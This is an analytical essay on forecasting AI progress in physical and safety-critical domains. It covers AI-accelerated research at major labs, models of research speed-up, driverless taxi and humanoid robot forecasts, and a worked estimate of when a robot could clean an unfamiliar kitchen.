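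AI has already taken over part of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the share of tasks assigned by its researchers that the company's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rise on the shorter tasks is a gain of about 1.05 in log-odds over seven months. At that rate, the agents would reach 99% on those tasks about two years and eight months after October.

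The true rate could be lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Progress is also uneven within AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. According to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, when OpenAI published earlier figures in September, people set the research priorities and still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's staff also complained about the agents' judgement, although they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2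 Astra.

When AI completes individual research tasks, the whole research process doesn't necessarily speed up, and reports from leading companies differ. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed in between or AI's help mostly offset other things that were slowing the company down.

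The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

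How much would such a speed-up help a robot company? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple model that helps to answer this, although she uses it to argue for very fast progress in AI itself. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment. In her model, researchers need both labour and experiments:

> speed of research = labour^α × experiments^(1 − α)

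Here α is the share of the result that depends on labour. For AI research, Cotra takes labour and experiments to be about equally important, so α is 0.5. Some AI progress comes from more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. With the number of experiments fixed, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

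On Cotra's figures, doubling the pace of progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in labour even in software. Physical research probably depends more on experiments. If α were 0.2 for household robots, ten times the labour with the same number of trials would speed up research by a factor of only 1.6. At 0.5, the factor would be 3.2. Nobody has measured α for robotics, and better simulators could raise it, but the calculation shows why doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic need not double it for household robots.

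The model also makes the optimistic assumption that extra thinking can make up for missing trials, when some steps take time regardless. Suppose a dependable household robot needs four years of software research, followed by six years of home trials, factory building and safety testing. If AI did the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from ten years to 6.4, and even instant research would only bring it down to six.

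Safety testing has the clearest examples. However good the software is, a fleet still has to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and a breast-screening study still has to wait about two years for the next screening. AI could reduce the number of such studies by producing designs that fail less often, or by persuading regulators to rely more on simulation, though someone would first have to check the simulations against data from real driving and real patients.

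*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Lee about when AI could keep itself going without people. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, argues that physical progress will be slow. His main example is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. The robots worked well when he visited six years earlier, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, which he suspects is because of repairs, staffing and thin profits. A business can't use a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, even if its software is perfect.

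Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Calculating from production growth gives roughly similar timescales. If companies made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would need a little over 13 years to build 100 million in total. Quadrupling production every year would cut this to about seven and a half years.

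Cotra replies that companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, which are not very useful, mainly because their "brains" are inadequate. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make existing robots useful at once, and sales would pay for more factories. She also expects companies to automate factories and mines while the software is still improving.

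Astra's skill with solid objects supports Cotra's view of the software, since it came without any new hardware. But Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis rested on almost the same argument, and the delay was in the software. Cotra can fairly reply that AI did not help much with research then but does now. That answers only the objection about software, though. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and even if AI designs a narrower one, it still has to be built and used on real shirts until it wears out to learn how long it lasts.

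## How forecasts for physical and safety-critical domains are made now

Forecasters now write better questions. Several forecasts that are still open come with a number, a date and a rule for deciding whether they came true, whereas Hinton never said how to measure whether software did better than radiologists. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a mix of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who were very accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

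Asking the same questions repeatedly shows who changes their mind when new evidence arrives. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert survey results also depend on how the questions are framed, who agrees to answer, and which numbers respondents start from.

### Driverless taxis

For example, the panel forecasts what share of US ride-hailing trips cars at Level 4 or above will provide in 2027 and 2030. The question includes the share in late 2024, which was 0.27%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

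Mayland assumes the share doubles every year, so 0.27% becomes 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. The experts' median would require the share to triple every year until 2027. Mayland suspects that other respondents expect taxis to keep pace with AI in general. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies still have to build cars and win permits city by city. The experts' median is therefore close to what the general-factor model would suggest, and Mayland's forecast is close to what the domain-bottleneck model would suggest.

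Mayland has been closer so far. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024, and its present fleet would give about 530,000, or 3.5 times as many. Rides would have grown fourfold by now if they had doubled every year, and ninefold if they had tripled. If Waymo's fleet grows steadily from 8,000 cars to 20,000 during 2027, as the company reportedly plans, and each car gives as many rides as in February, Waymo will average about 1.9 million rides a week that year. That is a little over 3% of trips if the total market hasn't grown. For the experts to be right, Tesla and Amazon's taxi company Zoox would have to supply more rides than Waymo.

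In software and mathematics, AI has progressed faster than the same panel expected. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's experts had also given AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one.

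That mathematics question also shows why the rule for settling a forecast matters. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, mainly because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication. He will probably be right about 2027 even though the proof already exists. A question about approved medical software could also settle as "no" for years after the software worked.

Forecasts for all cars are much lower than those for taxis. Goldman Sachs expects about 3 million autonomous vehicles on US roads in 2035, or 1% of the total. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that autonomous driving would not become widespread for at least a decade. Both forecasts are compatible with Mayland's 17%, since ride-hailing is a small part of all driving.

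### Household robots

Predictions for robots are further apart.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | It will build more than 100,000 home robots a year | End of 2027 | Factory plans |
| Metaculus forecasters | 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns from video will cost under $20,000 | Before 2030 | Pooled judgement |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks | Before 2031 | Pooled judgement |
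| Elon Musk | At least 100 million humanoids | 2031 | Expected progress in AI |
| AI experts | Robots could do 39% of domestic tasks | 2033 | Survey |
| Brett Adcock, Figure | Robots will do useful work in homes | Before 2035 | Better hardware and neural networks |
| Rodney Brooks | Dexterity in use will still be far below that of human hands | Beyond 2036 | Limits of hands and touch |
| Bank of America | Humanoids will reach households | 2040s | Industry will use them first |
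| Morgan Stanley | 10% of US households will have a humanoid | 2050 | Market projection |

Musk's forecast looks like an extension of recent growth. Denain and Rivière (*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach about 75 million in 2031. But they consider the trend anomalous, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

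Growth in humanoid robot sales already looks slower. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) gives an estimate of 36,000 sold in the first half of 2026, against 35,000 in all of 2025, so the annual rate of sales roughly doubled in nine months. If it kept doubling at that pace, companies would sell about 16 million in total by the end of 2031. Only 6,000 of the 36,000 were full-size humanoids controlled by AI. The rest were small, wheeled or pre-programmed machines.

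The dates companies forecast also tend to match what they sell. 1X, which sells to households, plans to make 10,000 robots in its factory's first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Figure AI's Brett Adcock said on a podcast that useful home robots were "single-digit years away", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*. Humanoid, a London company building robots for industry, told Sifted that household adoption would take 10 or 20 years.

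The wording of a forecasting question seems to matter a great deal. The estimate for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, but a cheap robot could meet the question's headline conditions and still be bad at housework. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* was at 49% in December 2025. That question requires a robot that does chores "to a high level of reliability" before 2030.

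Forecasters give a lower probability when a question sets an exact failure rate. *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* requires a robot to make at least 20 non-trivial dishes in three unfamiliar kitchens before 2030, failing no more than 1% of the time. Manifold's traders gave this 24% in September 2025. A year earlier, 296 people had put it at 27% on the original Metaculus page, written by Barnett. Cooking is also harder than most chores, so the failure rate may explain only part of the gap.

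The estimate of 3.47 million robots in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) comes from only 23 forecasters. Even if 1X meets its target and then holds production at 100,000 a year, it will have sold fewer than half a million robots by the date in that question.

Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't replace forecasts for physical and safety-critical domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century, but the definition of AGI used covers only non-physical work.

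### A worked forecast: cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose forecasters want to predict when a robot will first be able to clean up after dinner in a home it has never seen. The robot has to clear the table, load the dishwasher, wash the pans, wipe the surfaces and take out the trash, without human help and without breaking anything, in 99 out of 100 homes. The forecasters could extend the trend in robots' success rates, work out what the task requires, or look at how quickly earlier technologies developed and spread.

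No robot has cleaned a whole kitchen, so forecasters have no success rate to extrapolate. Erdil warns that extending a straight line through very low scores on robot tests could give a date decades or even centuries away. It is better to start with the success rate on single steps. If cleaning the kitchen takes 50 steps and any failure ruins the job, each step has to succeed 99.98% of the time for the whole job to succeed 99% of the time.

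Figure's robots completed a little over half of their trials in unfamiliar homes. If a typical trial had five steps, which is a guess, each step succeeded about 87% of the time. The failure rate per step would then have to fall about 650-fold, which takes just over nine halvings. The table starts from December 2026 and uses three doubling times that METR has measured, one for Tesla's driving and two for software.

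| Failures halve every | If one failed step ruins the evening | If the robot can retry each step once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months (Tesla) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 7 months (software, original estimate) | 2032 | 2028 |
| 3 months (software, 2026 estimate) | 2029 | 2027 |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because the robots in Figure's trials may already have retried some steps, and retrying can't undo some failures, such as a broken glass. No one has published the failure rates of successive robots on one fixed set of chores in new homes, so we don't know which row applies. A company could find out within a year or two by repeating the same test.

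Erdil prefers to forecast by reasoning from what a task requires. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999, when he estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI for 2029 from the falling cost of chips. Erdil criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for taking the opposite approach. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years, counting only savings on tasks that existing kinds of AI could help with.

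The data for kitchen robots could arrive soon. If 1X puts 10,000 robots into homes and operators control each for an hour a day, they will record 270,000 hours in 27 days, as much as Generalist had collected by late 2025. It is unknown whether that would be enough.

Feedback is also easier to get for household robots than for driverless cars. A family can see whether the pans are clean, and a company can use a fairly small trial to show that its robot is reliable enough. If a robot cleaned 300 different kitchens without a failure, its true failure rate would very probably be below 1%. A driverless fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to provide equivalent evidence about deaths.

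The remaining question is whether robot hands will be good enough. Brooks expects dexterity in deployed robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". But kitchen work doesn't require human-level dexterity, and simple grippers have already done tasks that Holson thought would require touch. If water-resistant hands like NEO's are good enough, and the software is ready about four years after the first large home fleets, a robot could pass in about 2031. If picking up wet forks and scrubbing pans requires much better hands, the date could easily be after 2036.

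**Past technologies.** Waymo took three and a half years to remove the employee from the driver's seat, and about six more to reach 14 cities. NEO's remote operators have a similar role to that employee. If the operators start work in homes at the end of 2026 and robots follow Waymo's schedule, a robot could work alone in the easiest homes by mid-2030 and in many kinds of home by 2036. But Waymo succeeded where Ford and Cruise failed, and a forecaster who used either of those companies as the model would predict that robots will never work alone in homes.

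Past growth rates are more useful for estimating when such robots would become common. The wartime, humanoid, vacuum and robot-arm figures below come from Denain and Rivière. The rocket figure comes from Brooks, who calls it a very high rate for any complex technology.

| Product | Time for yearly output or use to double |
|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months |
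| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| SpaceX Falcon 9 launches, 2018–2025 | 26 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums, 2022–2025 | 42 months |
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 98 months |

Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks and planes, but they are unlikely to do the same for household robots. Humanoids also need precision gears called reducers at their main joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of some types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. If a capable robot caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, they think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

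Putting a robot in 10% of US homes takes about 13 million robots, so it is very hard to see how any company could reach that share by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects it to be reached in 2050, according to the technology writer Bernard Marr. JPMorgan expects US factories to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and 1.5 million a year by 2035, according to *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (Gunn, 2026). If output grew steadily, these factories would make about 5 million from 2030 through 2035, enough for less than 4% of US households.

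Fortune (2026) cites a projection that warehouses, carmakers and other manufacturers will have 72% of installed humanoid robots by 2027. Brooks says that electrification, air travel and shipping containers each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

| Method | First robot to pass the kitchen test | What changes the date most |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' own trend | 2032, with a range of 2027 to 2042 | How fast failures fall, and whether the robot can fix its mistakes |
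| Data, feedback and hardware | About 2031, or after 2036 | Whether simple hands are good enough |
| Past technologies | 2030 in easy homes, 2036 in most; common in the 2040s | Which past technology is the best comparison |

The methods give closer estimates for the first success than for how many homes will have such a robot. The early 2030s seem the most reasonable guess for the first robot to pass, and the 2040s for one home in ten to have one. Success before 2030 would require failures to fall about as fast as they have in software, or robots that are very good at correcting themselves.

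### Early signs

Some measurements would show which of these dates is becoming more likely. The thresholds below are judgements about what would count as a large change by the end of 2028.

| Measurement | Recent level | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Remote help for driverless taxis | One stop every 200 miles in California | One every 1,000 miles in the same areas |
| Operator time per hour of housework | No reliable public figure | Under five minutes |
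| Success in unfamiliar homes | A little over half of Figure's trials | 95% on the same chores |
| Work without teleoperation | A day of folding napkins | A month of mixed chores in ordinary homes |
| Insurance for unsupervised medical AI | Some insurers exclude AI | Cover at or below the price for a doctor |
| Approval to remove the human check | EU approval for some normal mammograms | Routine use there, and a similar US approval |

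Brooks expects Waymo and Zoox to decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States. He considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for driverless taxis because it determines whether the business makes money. But a company can lower that rate by avoiding difficult roads. Similarly, a robot company can increase the hours its robots work without teleoperation by having them handle only towels. These figures are useful only if the roads or chores stay the same.

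Insurance prices are harder to skew toward optimism, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. They also take longer to become informative, since insurers need a record of claims.

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could sustain itself without people, but both would watch progress in robotics. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median estimate of 50 years. Cotra wants a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how often they need repair. Rapid growth in the number of cheap, durable humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were still poor.

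### What would count against each model

The taxi question will provide some evidence in early 2028. If general AI keeps improving quickly and the share for 2027 is near 2%, anyone who expected driverless taxis to spread at the pace of AI will have been wrong. But the low share would be weak evidence about capability, because a shortage of cars or permits could also cause it.

Robots offer a cleaner test if a laboratory puts each new general-purpose model into the same robot, with the same robot data, and repeats the same chores in new homes. If general capability keeps rising at its recent pace until the end of 2028 but the robot gets no better at handling plugs, cutlery and pans, the general-factor model would be of little use for forecasting housework, even if it still worked well for software.

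If a general-purpose model with no robot demonstrations cleaned 300 unfamiliar kitchens without a failure by the end of 2028, that would count against the domain-bottleneck model, because missing robot data could not have been the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials. If a successor succeeded nine times out of ten on the same robot, without demonstrations, that much smaller success would still show that general progress can help with tasks that require precise contact.

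Robot companies may also test the data explanation without intending to. If 1X records millions of hours in homes by 2029 and its robots still do no better in unfamiliar homes, the bottleneck must be something else, such as the robots' hands or the training methods. Supporters of the bottleneck model should say now which obstacle they expect to matter, because otherwise they can name a different one afterwards.

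Brooks's forecast about robot hands is hard to settle because "pathetic" has no agreed meaning. A fair test would be whether robots routinely do Holson's duvet and playing-card tasks before 2036. Brooks also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people "without new types of mechanical systems", so a safe humanoid with a new mechanical system for balancing would not prove him wrong.

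In radiology, the evidence will take until about 2030. If European screening programmes let software clear mammograms alone from 2027, researchers could start comparing cancers found between screenings about two years later. If the results were good and insurance cover and wider approval quickly followed, that would support the view that institutional obstacles shrink once software is clearly safe. If the results were good but hospitals still had to pay a radiologist to check every image in 2032, payment and liability rules would have been a better guide for forecasters than the software's accuracy.
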